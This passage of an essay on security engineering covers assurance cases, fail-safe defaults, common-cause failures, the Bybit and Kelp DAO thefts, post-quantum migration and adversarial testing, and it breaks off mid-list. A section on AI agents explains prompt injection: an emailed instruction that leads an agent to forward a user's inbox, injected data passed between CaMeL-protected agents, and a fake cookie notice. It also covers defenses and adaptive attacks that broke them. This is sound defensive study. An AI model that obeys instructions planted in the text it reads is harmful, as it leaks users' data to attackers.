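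A weakness that is harmless on one website can do harm simply because hundreds of sites share it. A commenter under the post recalled a notorious spammer who had told reporters that people who did not want his email could just delete it. Strangers responded by signing him up for catalogs on hundreds of websites, harassing him at home with an overwhelming amount of paper mail.

The donotreply.com case, in which a stranger received companies' misdirected email, shows why even a single oddity deserves attention. The companies believed that replies to that address went nowhere, which was doubtful even before anyone registered the domain. According to Coral, an ordinary paranoid estimates how likely somebody is to register it and moves on to more urgent threats. Coral reacts to the false belief itself, because anything else that depends on it may be wrong too.

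Coral looks for ways to make it irrelevant where bounced mail ends up, instead of studying where it goes. The sender could stop bounced messages from including the original text, use a reply address it owns, or keep bank details out of ordinary email. Another commenter was surprised that so few people knew about RFC 2606, an internet standard that reserves some domain names so nobody can register them.

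Good programmers sometimes dismiss an anomaly for a reason that is correct only if nobody is trying to cause the anomaly. One of Felten's readers described file formats that mark the beginning and end of an attachment with a random string of 32 bytes. A program may skip checking whether the string occurs inside the attachment, since the odds of that are practically zero. But if the program builds the string from the machine's identifier, the time and a counter, someone who knows these may predict the string and write a file that contains it. The reader thought the odds of a match could then rise to 1 in 100 or better.

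Felten did not count how often harmless failures lead to trouble, and a company that investigated every anomaly would face the drawbacks described in the previous section. The written story helps engineers sort anomalies, because they can ask which of its statements each one disproves. A misspelled menu item probably disproves none. An input that crashes the operating system disproves the claim that the designer knows what the code does with its input, which is why the OpenBSD project treats such crashes as security holes.

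### Threat models and assurance cases

Few companies write down a safety story in the form Coral describes. Companies more often use threat modeling, which lists attacks, or an assurance case, which lists claims and the evidence for them.

In threat modeling, a team diagrams how data moves through the system, marks where it arrives from people the team does not control, and asks what an attacker could do at each point. Many teams use STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist of six kinds of threat: impersonating someone, tampering with data, denying having taken an action, exposing information, blocking a service and gaining extra privileges. This is ordinary paranoia in an organized form, and it stops people from forgetting well-known attacks.

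This method misses threats when the diagram is incomplete. A diagram of a login page and a database does not show the backup tapes from which anyone could read the passwords. Teams also tend to mark a threat as dealt with once they have some measure against it, and by that standard Amber's hidden key would be enough to deal with the theft of the password file.

An assurance case starts with a claim, for example that only a patient's own doctors can read the patient's records. Its writers divide the claim into smaller ones and attach evidence to each, such as a test result, a proof or a record of inspections. British regulators have long asked for safety cases of this kind from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. The format is close to Coral's, since assumptions are supposed to appear as claims that need support.

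The weakness of an assurance case is that the people writing it usually know what conclusion they have to reach. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. They had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown for some thirty years. Assurance cases can also contain the language that Coral objects to. A claim that "access controls are adequate", with a certificate attached, looks well supported but gives a reviewer little to disprove.

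A team can use the two methods to correct each other by checking its list of attacks against its list of claims. Each attack should fail because of a claim in the case. If it would fail for some other reason, the team has relied on something it did not write down. If it would succeed, a claim is false or missing.

### An AI agent that reads hostile text

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to search files or send email. The model receives the user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it does not reliably tell them apart. An attacker can therefore email the agent an instruction to forward the user's messages, and the agent may follow it. This attack is called prompt injection.

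One response is to filter the text, either with a detector that looks for malicious instructions or with another model that rewrites incoming documents to remove them. The safety story then includes a statement such as "the filter recognizes malicious instructions", which is the kind of hope Coral rejects. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argued that a filter that catches 99 percent of attacks is useless in security, because the attacker's job is to find the remaining 1 percent. If each new wording had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who tried a hundred would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that existing defenses reduce the risk, but that some risk of confusing trusted instructions with untrusted text remains as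 long as both share the same context.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper, introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defense that does not depend on recognizing attacks. Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. A privileged model receives only this request and writes a short program: fetch the last email, extract Bob's address, and send the reminder to it. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls a quarantined model to extract the address. The quarantined model can read the email but has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable whose value the privileged model never receives. If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, the agent does not carry it out, because the program has no step that forwards the inbox.

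Willison had proposed using two separate models in 2023, and the DeepMind researchers found a gap in that design. The email can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, so the planned reminder goes to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. An address taken from an email inherits the email's tag. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against written rules, and it can prompt the user to approve an unknown recipient. Schneier on Security's *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) said CaMeL "seems like an important advance".

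With CaMeL, as with hashing, the designer assumes the worst has already happened. Even if the attacker's text controls the quarantined model's output, the attacker cannot add a step to the program. The designer must instead assume that the privileged model's input contains only trusted text, that the interpreter follows the program, and that the tags and rules are correct.

#### Scores and costs

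The usual test is AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks in email, banking, travel and workplace chat, combined with planted attacks. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compared several defenses in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the underlying model. They took CaMeL's figures from the CaMeL paper because they could not fully reproduce them.

| Defense (GPT-4o) | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
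|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Injection detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Sanitizer (model that rewrites tool output) | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |

CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. Tokens are the units of text that model providers charge for.

The sanitizer stopped every attack and completed more tasks than CaMeL, but Bhagwatkar and colleagues concluded that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. A zero in the last column means only that none of the attacks in the collection worked. That score is the only evidence that the sanitizer is safe, and an attack with new wording could disprove it. The argument that CaMeL is safe is based on how its interpreter works, so the benchmark only checks that the software does what its designers intended.

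CaMeL's task scores vary a good deal. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defense, reports an adapted run in which CaMeL again stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own system completed 59 and let 4 attacks through. CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less with better models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

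Most of the failures Peters-Gill and colleagues examined came from committing to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds something unexpected, but CaMeL can follow only the branches that the privileged model included in the plan. Better planning helps, but some requests conflict with the guarantee itself. For example, to carry out the request "Do everything on the to-do list in this email", the agent would have to let the email's contents determine its actions.

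In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual comparison is unfair to designs like CaMeL. These designs complete up to 30 percent fewer tasks when they work without human help. But real agents without such a defense often ask the user to approve every consequential action, and benchmarks do not count those interruptions. When Kolluri and colleagues counted them, a basic version of this kind of defense needed up to 1.5 times fewer approvals than an ordinary agent, without completing fewer tasks. Their own agent, Prudentia, which knows the rules and plans around them, cut approvals by up to 1.9 times compared with an earlier Microsoft design.

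Prudentia can ask the user to vouch for a whole email once, so a to-do list with ten items needs one approval instead of ten. But the argument that the system is safe then assumes that the user read the email carefully. Willison worries that users won't, because people who get too many requests start approving all of them.

#### Assumptions that CaMeL's users had missed

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found an assumption like the secret password file. They connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database to email the data to an outside address. They then asked the first agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. It got the data from a database agent, and both agents ignored the planted instruction. But the first agent then pasted a summary of the data into its request to a notification agent, whose privileged model treated the whole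 request as the user's own words and added a step that emailed the data out.

Each agent had kept to its own plan, but the guarantee failed because it depended on requests containing only trusted text. That stopped being true when agents began writing requests to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with a separate channel for data and an interpreter that refuses any instruction built from a tool's output. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the fix. On the maintenance tasks, the fix lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average.

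An attacker can also influence which of the steps already in a plan an agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their plans include routine branches such as "if there is a cookie notice, close it." An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice got the agent to click on it, which opened the attacker's website. The agent followed its plan, but the plan relied on a model's description of the screen. Tags and rules help less here, because the position of a click doesn't show what the click will do.

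This version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and Foerster and colleagues report that it keeps up to 57 percent of a leading model's performance. That figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. By that measure, the protected agent solved 62 of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved undefended. It solved 31 of them on a single attempt.

CaMeL checks its rules at each tool call, so it may detect a missing approval only at the end of a long job. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates the plan into a simplified model and checks every path through it before any tool runs. For instance, a company might require approval from the incident response team before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If a path breaks this rule, the privileged language model receives that path as feedback and can add the missing step.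 Because of the simplification, the check sometimes rejects a safe plan.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, comes closest to the written story that Coral asked for. Dongol proves security results for agents that fix their plan in advance, and lists seven assumptions that a real system must satisfy for the results to apply. An engineer can check most of them. Every tool call must pass through a monitor that decides on one request at a time. A new session must erase everything the model kept from untrusted text. The attacker must not be able to write to any source the system trusts, so a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders can't be treated as trusted. Showing the user a reply must have no effect that the attacker can see, so a reply can't load an image from the attacker's server.

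One of Dongol's examples shows how much the wording of such a statement can matter. A user approves a reply, and the system records that the agent may now send one message. Before the agent sends the reply, it obeys an instruction in an email and uses the approval to send private data to the attacker. "The user approves every message" was false, because the user had approved only the use of the sending tool. If the approval covers the exact text, the agent can send nothing else. An attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether the private data happened to be identical to the approved reply.

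## Planning for parts of the defense to fail

Even a careful explanation of why a system is safe may contain a false statement. The designer can't know in advance which statement it will be, but can decide what the system will do when something is missing, broken or unfamiliar, and can limit how far an attacker can get from any one part of it.

### Refusing by default

Much of the standard advice dates from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They offered these as a substitute for a method of building large systems without flaws, which nobody had. One principle is the fail-safe default, which leaves the system in a harmless state when something is unknown, missing or broken. For access to information, they took the harmless state to be refusal, so the system denies every request unless a rule permits it.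 Another, least privilege, gives each program and user only the permissions the job requires.

The usual way to refuse by default is an allow-list, which names what is permitted and refuses everything else. A block-list does the reverse. Suppose a company wants to keep dangerous attachments out of its email. It could block 40 file types known to run programs, or it could allow only PDFs, pictures and plain text. Then an attacker discovers that another file type, which nobody at the company has heard of, can also run programs. That type is on neither list, so the block-list lets it in, while the allow-list keeps it out even though whoever wrote it didn't know about the attack. Something similar happened around the start of 2023, after Microsoft had begun to block macros, small programs inside Office documents, in files from the internet. Criminals switched to emailing OneNote notebooks with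 malicious files inside.

Saltzer and Schroeder argue that mistakes in an allow-list are easier to notice than mistakes in a block-list. If an allow-list omits a type of file that staff need, somebody complains the same day, but a block-list that omits a dangerous type seems to work because ordinary users never send such files.

An allow-list does not stop an attack that uses a permitted item, such as a PDF that exploits a bug in the PDF reader. Least privilege limits the damage, since an attacker who takes over the reader gains little if the program can open only the current file and has no network connection. An allow-list also works only if every request passes through it, which Saltzer and Schroeder made a separate principle. A filter on email, for example, does not examine files on a USB stick. Yudkowsky recommends an allow-list for an AI system's capabilities, so that the system waits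 for an operator's approval before using a new one.

### When the safe state does harm

Saltzer and Schroeder count three kinds of security violation: releasing information, changing it, and denying its use to people who are entitled to it. A system that refuses access whenever a request is doubtful reduces the first two but makes the third easier. An attacker may even create the doubt on purpose. A burglar, for example, can set off an alarm night after night until the owner switches it off.

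Which state is harmless also depends on who might get hurt. Locksmiths call an electric lock "fail-safe" if it opens when the power goes out and "fail-secure" if it stays shut. A door that fails locked protects the stock from thieves but can kill people in a fire. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a store's emergency exit, which avoids this conflict by letting people out but not in. A hospital's record system has no similar difference to rely on. If the server that checks permissions goes down, refusing every request protects patients' privacy but may hide an allergy from a doctor who needs to know. Many hospitals therefore let staff override the refusal in an emergency, and they review each override afterward.

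The choice is easier for the payment company that holds $200 million of its customers' money. A few hours without payments would annoy customers, but a wrong payment can't be reversed. The company should stop payments when it is in doubt, and expect that somebody will sometimes trigger a stop on purpose.

### What the seventh key adds

Another way to prepare for failure is to add layers, so that an attacker who gets through one meets the next. This is reasonable if the layers fail for different reasons. In a common-cause failure, one fault or attack defeats several layers at once, and Coral's seven hidden keys show how much difference that makes.

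Let p be the chance that a thief finds any one key, and c the chance of an attack that takes them all together, such as a bug that lets the thief read the whole disk. If the separate thefts are independent, the chance of losing all n keys is

c + (1 − c) × p^n.

In the table, p is 10 percent. In the last column, each key after the first needs its own special code to hide it, and that code adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of the shared bug. The figures are illustrative.

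| Keys | Independent thefts only | With a 1% attack that takes all | If each extra key also adds 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% | 2.09% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.10% | 1.30% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 1.31% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 1.00% | 1.60% |

By the first calculation, seven keys are 100,000 times safer than two. With the shared attack included, they are only about twice as safe, and nearly all of that improvement comes from the third key. In the last column, seven keys are less safe than three. Adding keys cannot bring the risk below 1 percent, so a designer who wants to do better has to work on the shared bug.

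An added part can also weaken a design directly. The German Enigma machine enciphered letters by sending a current through rotating wheels. In 1926 its makers added a reflector, which sent the current back through the wheels by a different path. In a machine with three wheels, this raised the number of substitutions from three to seven, and it let an operator decipher a message with the same settings used to encipher it. But the current could never return along the wire it had arrived on, so no letter could stand for itself.

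That helped codebreakers work out where a suspected phrase might appear in a message. They could slide the phrase along the enciphered text and discard every position where any letter matched. For a 20-letter phrase, a wrong position has about a 46 percent chance, (25/26)^20, of surviving this test, so they could discard more than half of the wrong positions before doing any harder work.

In the dialogue that MIRI published, Coral describes an amateur who applies twenty homemade ciphers one after another, believing they can't all be breakable. Coral expects an intern at the US National Security Agency to break them all in an afternoon. Coral still likes backups, but wants one main defense that should hold by itself. Coral would add further layers only where they don't make the system harder to understand or give attackers more ways in.

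Extra layers help most when no single event is likely to defeat them all. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended requiring two keys for this reason, provided that different programs, organizations or people hold them. They also advised designers to minimize the mechanisms that all users share. Hashing the password file and also making it unreadable creates two fairly independent layers. A thief might get past one through a bug that exposes the disk, or the other through a mathematical discovery about the hash, but neither would help with the remaining layer.

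### Three signers and one web page

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion even though it had several people hold the keys. It kept a large store of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in a cold wallet, which is kept offline for long-term storage. At least three employees had to sign every transfer out of it, and they prepared and approved the transfers on a website run by another company, Safe{Wallet}. On February 21, 2025, they signed what looked like a routine transfer and lost control of the wallet, which held 401,347 ether. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to the North Korean state.

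The attackers had started with the supplier. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, they tricked a Safe{Wallet} developer earlier that month, took over the developer's computer, and stole tokens that proved the developer had already logged in to the company's cloud account, which got them past the second login factor. The attackers worked during the developer's normal hours to avoid standing out. They changed the website on the afternoon of February 19, almost 47 hours before the theft, according to Coinspeaker's *Safe{Wallet} Under Fire*. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that the malicious code was gone from the site two minutes after the theft.

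Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed what the altered page did:

1. It checked whether the wallet was Bybit's. For everyone else, the site worked normally.
2. It saved a copy of the transfer that the signer wanted to make.
3. It sent a different transaction to the signer's own device for signature.
4. It put the original details back, now attached to a signature for the other transaction, and passed them on.

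The substituted transaction gave the attackers control of Bybit's wallet without moving any money. The wallet was a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, with two parts. One part held the funds and recorded the address of the other, which contained the rules for spending them. The transaction made the wallet run the attackers' code with the wallet's own authority. The code's only function, which the attackers had labeled "transfer" to look like an ordinary payment, replaced the recorded address with the address of rules they had written. The attackers then used those rules to empty the wallet.

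The account of what the signers saw rests partly on inference. Rivas and colleagues think that the website showed the intended transfer. The signers' devices may have shown the actual transaction, but as long strings of digits in which the most important difference was a 1 in place of a 0. Even a careful signer might not have been alarmed by the 1, because Bybit had deliberately made a transaction of the same type in January.

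If each of three signers had an independent one-in-ten chance of missing a fraudulent transfer, all three would miss it one time in a thousand. But Bybit's signers all relied on the same website to see what they were signing, so one altered page could mislead them all. A fourth signer looking at that page would have added almost no protection, whereas one signer who decoded the transaction with different software on a different machine could have stopped the theft.

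The Wilson Center suggests this sort of independent check, along with a delay on large withdrawals. The delay would also have to cover changes to the wallet's rules. The fatal transaction had an amount of zero, so a rule based only on the amount would not have delayed it, and once the attackers had replaced the wallet's rules, they could have left out the delay.

Rivas and colleagues also recommend something close to least privilege. Bybit needed its wallet to make simple transfers, yet the wallet could run anybody's code if three people signed. A contract that could only make transfers would have blocked the attackers' method and made requests easier for signers to read. The attackers might still have changed the destination of a transfer. To prevent that, the contract could restrict transfers to an allow-list of destinations, such as Bybit's own everyday wallet, no matter what the website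 displayed or how many people signed.

### A fallback that helped the attackers

The theft from Kelp DAO on April 18, 2026 resembles the Bybit theft in some ways, and investigators attribute it to the same North Korean group. The attackers took 116,500 rsETH tokens issued by Kelp, worth about $292 million in total, from a bridge, a service that lets people move tokens between blockchains. One blockchain can't read another, so the bridge releases tokens on one chain only when an outside verifier confirms that a matching message exists on the other.

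According to LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), Kelp once required two verifiers but later reduced this to one. LayerZero makes the messaging system behind the bridge and also ran the remaining verifier. At this level Kelp had a single point of failure, because there was no second verifier for a shared fault to defeat. The common-cause failure occurred inside the remaining verifier.

LayerZero's verifier read the blockchain through several servers, some owned by LayerZero and others by outside providers. In March the attackers had persuaded a LayerZero developer to download a malicious programming project. As at Safe{Wallet}, they stole a session that was already logged in. Two of LayerZero's internal servers ran in separate regions and had no direct connection, but the attackers used the stolen session to reach both. They altered the two servers to give false answers to the verifier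 and true ones to the company's monitoring tools.

The verifier could still get correct data from the unaltered outside servers, so the attackers flooded them with traffic. The verifier then switched to the two altered servers, the only ones still responding. Sixty-five minutes after the flood began, it confirmed a message that nobody had sent.

LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the next day, credits least privilege with keeping the attackers out of the verifier itself. That limited them, but they didn't need to control the verifier once they controlled everything it read. The automatic switch did more harm by keeping the service running when servers failed, as its designers had intended. If the verifier had stopped confirming anything until the outside servers came back, the attackers could still have halted the bridge and annoyed users for as long as they kept up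 the flood, but the $292 million probably wouldn't have been stolen.

Kelp had one safe state of its own, an emergency pause. The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026) reports that Kelp used it about 46 minutes after the theft and blocked two more attempts. But the attackers already had the stolen tokens, and they used most of them as collateral for loans from Aave, a lending service, which estimated its possible losses at $124 million to $230 million.

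LayerZero at first blamed Kelp for ignoring its advice not to rely on a single verifier. Kelp replied that one verifier was the default setting and that LayerZero had confirmed it as appropriate, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO shifts blame to LayerZero for $292 million exploit* (2026). An analysis that found the same setup in 47 percent of about 2,665 active applications gives Kelp's account some support. If nearly half of a company's customers use a dangerous setting, telling them to change it is not working. The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026) reports that LayerZero admitted in May that it should not have let its verifier act alone for high-value transfers. LayerZero now refuses to do so.

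LayerZero is also changing its default settings to at least five verifiers where that many exist, and three elsewhere. A second verifier would very probably have stopped this attack if it had read from different servers. Five verifiers that depend on the same outside provider, or run the same software, could all fail together, much like Coral's seven keys on one disk. LayerZero is writing a second version of its own software in a different programming language.

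### A small core and what happens if it breaks

Large programs have too many parts for anyone to examine them all closely. In 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described a design in which a small secure core guards everything else and gets the strictest scrutiny. The rest of the software, the edges, runs in sandboxes that give each program access only to the files and connections it needs. This design applies least privilege to a whole system and allows the designer to assume that the edges contain bugs.

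Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system has a million lines of code, with one exploitable flaw in every 50,000 lines. If any flaw can expose everything, an attacker has 20 to choose from. Now suppose that only 10,000 lines form the core, and that intensive review, perhaps including mathematical proof, reduces the flaw rate there to a tenth of what it was. The expected number of flaws in the core is then 0.02. The edges still contain about 20, but each one exposes only what is in its sandbox.

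The designer has to draw the boundary between core and edge in the right place. At Bybit, the contract on the blockchain checked the signatures correctly and executed the signed transaction. But the signers had to trust the website to know what they were approving, so the website was part of the core in practice, even though it held no keys and could not move money by itself. A core that depends on human approval also needs a trustworthy way to show people what they are approving.

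When the core fails, every sandbox fails, because the core enforces them all. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an early example in which hardware confined each program to its own range of memory and a supervisor program set the ranges. If the supervisor set a range wrongly, a program could read another program's data even though the hardware worked correctly. Designers accept this common cause of failure in exchange for making that failure unlikely.

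Controls outside the core can still limit the damage. The payment company's $4 million cap does this, as long as the core that makes automatic payments can't reach the keys to the rest of the money. The company can also keep backups where the core has no permission to erase them. It also needs a way to replace a broken core, which is harder to do safely. Bybit's attackers got in through this kind of mechanism, which let the wallet's owners change its rules by changing one address. LayerZero instead made the contract at the center of its system impossible for anyone to alter or pause, which stops an attacker from replacing it but also stops LayerZero from repairing it.

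### Replacing a foundation

Almost every core relies on cryptography that its designers did not invent and can't check. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies told the US government, named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026) likewise concludes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that a sudden collapse of cryptography isn't imminent.

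A weakness of this kind could defeat even the precautions that Bybit and Kelp lacked. If a company used three signers on three machines from three manufacturers, but all three signed with the same algorithm, one mathematical discovery might let an attacker forge all three signatures. Adding signers would not help, so the company would have to change the algorithm.

Fortunately, replacements exist. Cryptographers had spent years preparing for quantum computers, which could break much of today's public-key cryptography, and NIST published its first standards for "post-quantum" algorithms in 2024. These rest on different mathematics, and according to Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), the new weaknesses do not affect them. The work therefore turned out to be useful against a discovery unrelated to quantum computers. In the statement, Anthropic, OpenAI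 and six other companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the US government's call for everyone to hurry. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI moved the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with the most critical systems going first.

Since the companies named no algorithms, other organizations can't tell from the statement which of their systems are at risk. They have to find out where they use the older cryptography, and many have never made a list. Designers can make the next change easier by recording which algorithm protects each piece of data and by keeping that choice in one replaceable part of the program. They also have to make sure the program refuses the old algorithm after the switch, even if an attacker asks for it.

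The replacement may have flaws too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that researchers using the model Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The attack affected no production systems. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), considered the timing lucky because, if AI is going to become skilled at breaking codes, it is better for that to happen while people are still choosing the new ones.

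One precaution during the change is to combine an old algorithm with a new one, as several web browsers already do when they set up a secure connection. The two sides agree on one secret with each algorithm and mix the secrets into a single key, so an eavesdropper has to recover both. The extra layer helps because the two algorithms rest on different mathematics, although a bug in the software that handles both secrets could still expose both.

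Switching to a new encryption scheme protects only future messages. An eavesdropper who has stored old ones can decrypt them once a method becomes available, and the sender can do nothing about the copies. A company whose data must stay secret for decades therefore has a reason to switch well before anyone demonstrates an attack.

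## Testing a design against attackers who adapt

Companies that replace their cryptography will test the new software before they rely on it. The tests can show that two machines still connect and can read each other's messages, but not that an eavesdropper can't read them too. *Security in the Real World* (Schneier, 1999) makes this point about encryption products in general. You can watch a program encrypt and decrypt a file and still have no idea whether the program is secure.

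### What a hundred million tests leave out

A bridge builder needs one design that works under the loads the bridge will meet. A defender needs one design against which every feasible attack fails. If D is a design and A is an attack, the two claims are:

- Bridge: there is a D that works.
- Defense: there is a D such that, for every feasible A, A fails against D.

Testing a bridge under realistic loads provides strong evidence that it will hold, because next year's traffic will resemble the traffic in the test. But a failed attack on a computer system shows only that the system resists that attack, and the attacker can use what they learned from the failure to choose the next one.

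Suppose a program handles 100 million random inputs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − p)^100,000,000,

which is about 5 percent when p is 3 in 100 million. We can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100 million. That is good news for reliability. If a million people a day use the program in ways that resemble the test inputs, it should fail no more than about once a month.

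But as with Coral's one-kilobyte program, an attacker who has read the code does not draw inputs at random. If one particular string of eight bytes gave its sender an administrator's powers, 100 million random tests would have about a 1 in 180 billion chance of including it. The tests put an upper limit on the share of possible inputs that cause trouble, but not on how often an attacker's chosen inputs will.

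Testers can also try known attacks, which is much better than trying random input. But Schneier warned that no checklist is complete. He described art thieves in California who got into houses by cutting through the walls with a chainsaw, so an inspector who had checked every door and window would have missed the way in.

A fixed list of attacks becomes even less informative once designers have seen it, since they can build a defense that stops everything on the list and little else. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense it targets. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, found that adaptive attacks broke 12 published defenses for language models, most of them more than 90 percent of the time, although the original evaluations of most of those defenses had found attack success rates near zero. This is a good reason to distrust the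 zero success rate of AgentDojo's ready-made prompt injections against the sanitizer.

### Who should do the attacking

Designers usually attack their own systems first, and often stop there. In 1998 Schneier wrote that anyone, skilled or not, can invent a cipher they can't break themselves. Cory Doctorow later named this Schneier's law. Schneier acknowledged in *Schneier's Law* that the idea is much older, and that Charles Babbage had complained in 1864 that even slightly experienced codebreakers felt sure they could invent an unbreakable cipher. Schneier's own concern was that people treat their failure to break a cipher as evidence that nobody can.

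Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, made this mistake as a student in the early 1970s. He invented a cipher that he thought would defeat any intelligence agency. Years later he found the same cipher in introductory textbooks, where breaking it was a homework exercise.

Some invented numbers show how little a designer's own failure proves. Suppose 90 percent of new designs have a serious flaw, and the designer would notice such a flaw 10 percent of the time. If the designer looks and finds nothing, the chance that the design is flawed falls only to

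(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1) ≈ 89 percent.

If an expert team that would find a serious flaw 80 percent of the time also finds none, we should lower the estimate much further. Starting again from 90 percent, one such failure lowers it to 64 percent, and three lower it to about 7 percent, provided the teams don't all overlook the same things. Three teams with the same tools and training may provide little more evidence than one.

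This is why Schneier wants to know what someone has broken before he listens to their claim that something is secure. A record of breaking similar systems is a rough guide to how likely they were to find a flaw if one existed. The systems should be similar since someone who breaks ciphers for a living may know little about web pages. Testers also need the source code and design documents. Schneier's firm refused to test products without them, because the client would be paying mostly for the time it took to work out how the product functioned, and an attacker may be willing to spend that time.

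The US government's competition for a new encryption standard in the late 1990s worked much like this. Rival cryptographers had broken four of the 15 submitted ciphers by June 1999, one of them in the question session after its inventors presented it. The five favorites in a poll of cryptographers all came from teams that included codebreakers. Schneier had entered a cipher and sold security testing, so he had an interest in praising this approach, but the broken ciphers are evidence for his view. Even so, he wanted people to spend a couple more years trying to break the favorites before anyone trusted them.

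### Paying strangers to break it

Few companies can attract that much free attention from experts. Many offer a bug bounty instead, a standing promise to pay outsiders who report flaws. The company publishes which products are covered, what testers may do to them, and roughly how much it pays for each kind of flaw. A finder reports the flaw privately, with instructions for reproducing it. Staff confirm the flaw, judge how serious it is, pay the finder and write a fix. The finder normally keeps quiet until users have had time to install the fix.

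The rules can reward people for attacking one layer of a defense at a time. Mozilla's Firefox browser displays each website in a sandboxed process with few powers, so an attacker usually has to take over that process and then escape from it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that someone looking for an escape is allowed to alter the code inside the sandbox, as if an attacker already controlled it. Mozilla therefore learns about holes in the sandbox even when nobody knows how to take over the process inside it.

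One commenter on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky's dialogue about the merchant drones, first thought of building a sandboxed version of the system and paying people to break it. The commenter thought this would be fairly easy to sell to management and would put the system under real optimization pressure, but suspected it wasn't sufficient and asked why. Another reader wondered why the character Coral didn't tell the company to offer $10 million for every security hole.

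Someone pointed out in reply that the company's leader, Mr. Topaz, wants cheap measures and would not take unlikely-sounding bugs seriously. They added that real bounties already fail when companies refuse to pay for flaws that don't seem important to the person in charge. The objection is serious because a bounty brings in people who can find flaws but leaves the company to judge what they found. People will also soon stop sending strange reports to a company that dismisses them.

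Even a well-run bounty covers only what people are allowed to attack. Bybit's wallet contract checked signatures correctly, and the thieves got in through another company's developer and website. A bounty on the contract alone would probably not have prevented the theft. An unclaimed bounty is also hard to interpret. The system may be strong, but it is also possible that no skilled person thought the reward was worth a month's work, or that somebody found a flaw and sold it to criminals for more.

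The $10 million offer would deal with the last two possibilities, but only a company with very few flaws could afford to make it. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 180 high-severity flaws that a single AI model had found in Firefox. Paying $10 million for each would have cost $1.8 billion.

### What AI found in Firefox

Until recently, AI was more of a nuisance than a help to people who receive bug reports. Mozilla recalls that only months earlier, AI-written reports to open-source projects were mostly known as "unwanted slop". Anyone could generate a plausible report in seconds, but a programmer might need hours to show it was wrong.

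Mozilla reduced this problem by making the model prove each claim. Its engineers built a harness, software that gives a model tools and instructions, on top of their existing testing system. It works roughly as follows:

1. The harness gives the model part of the code, tells it that there is a bug there, and asks it to find the bug.
2. The model forms a theory and writes a test case, such as a web page that should trigger the bug.
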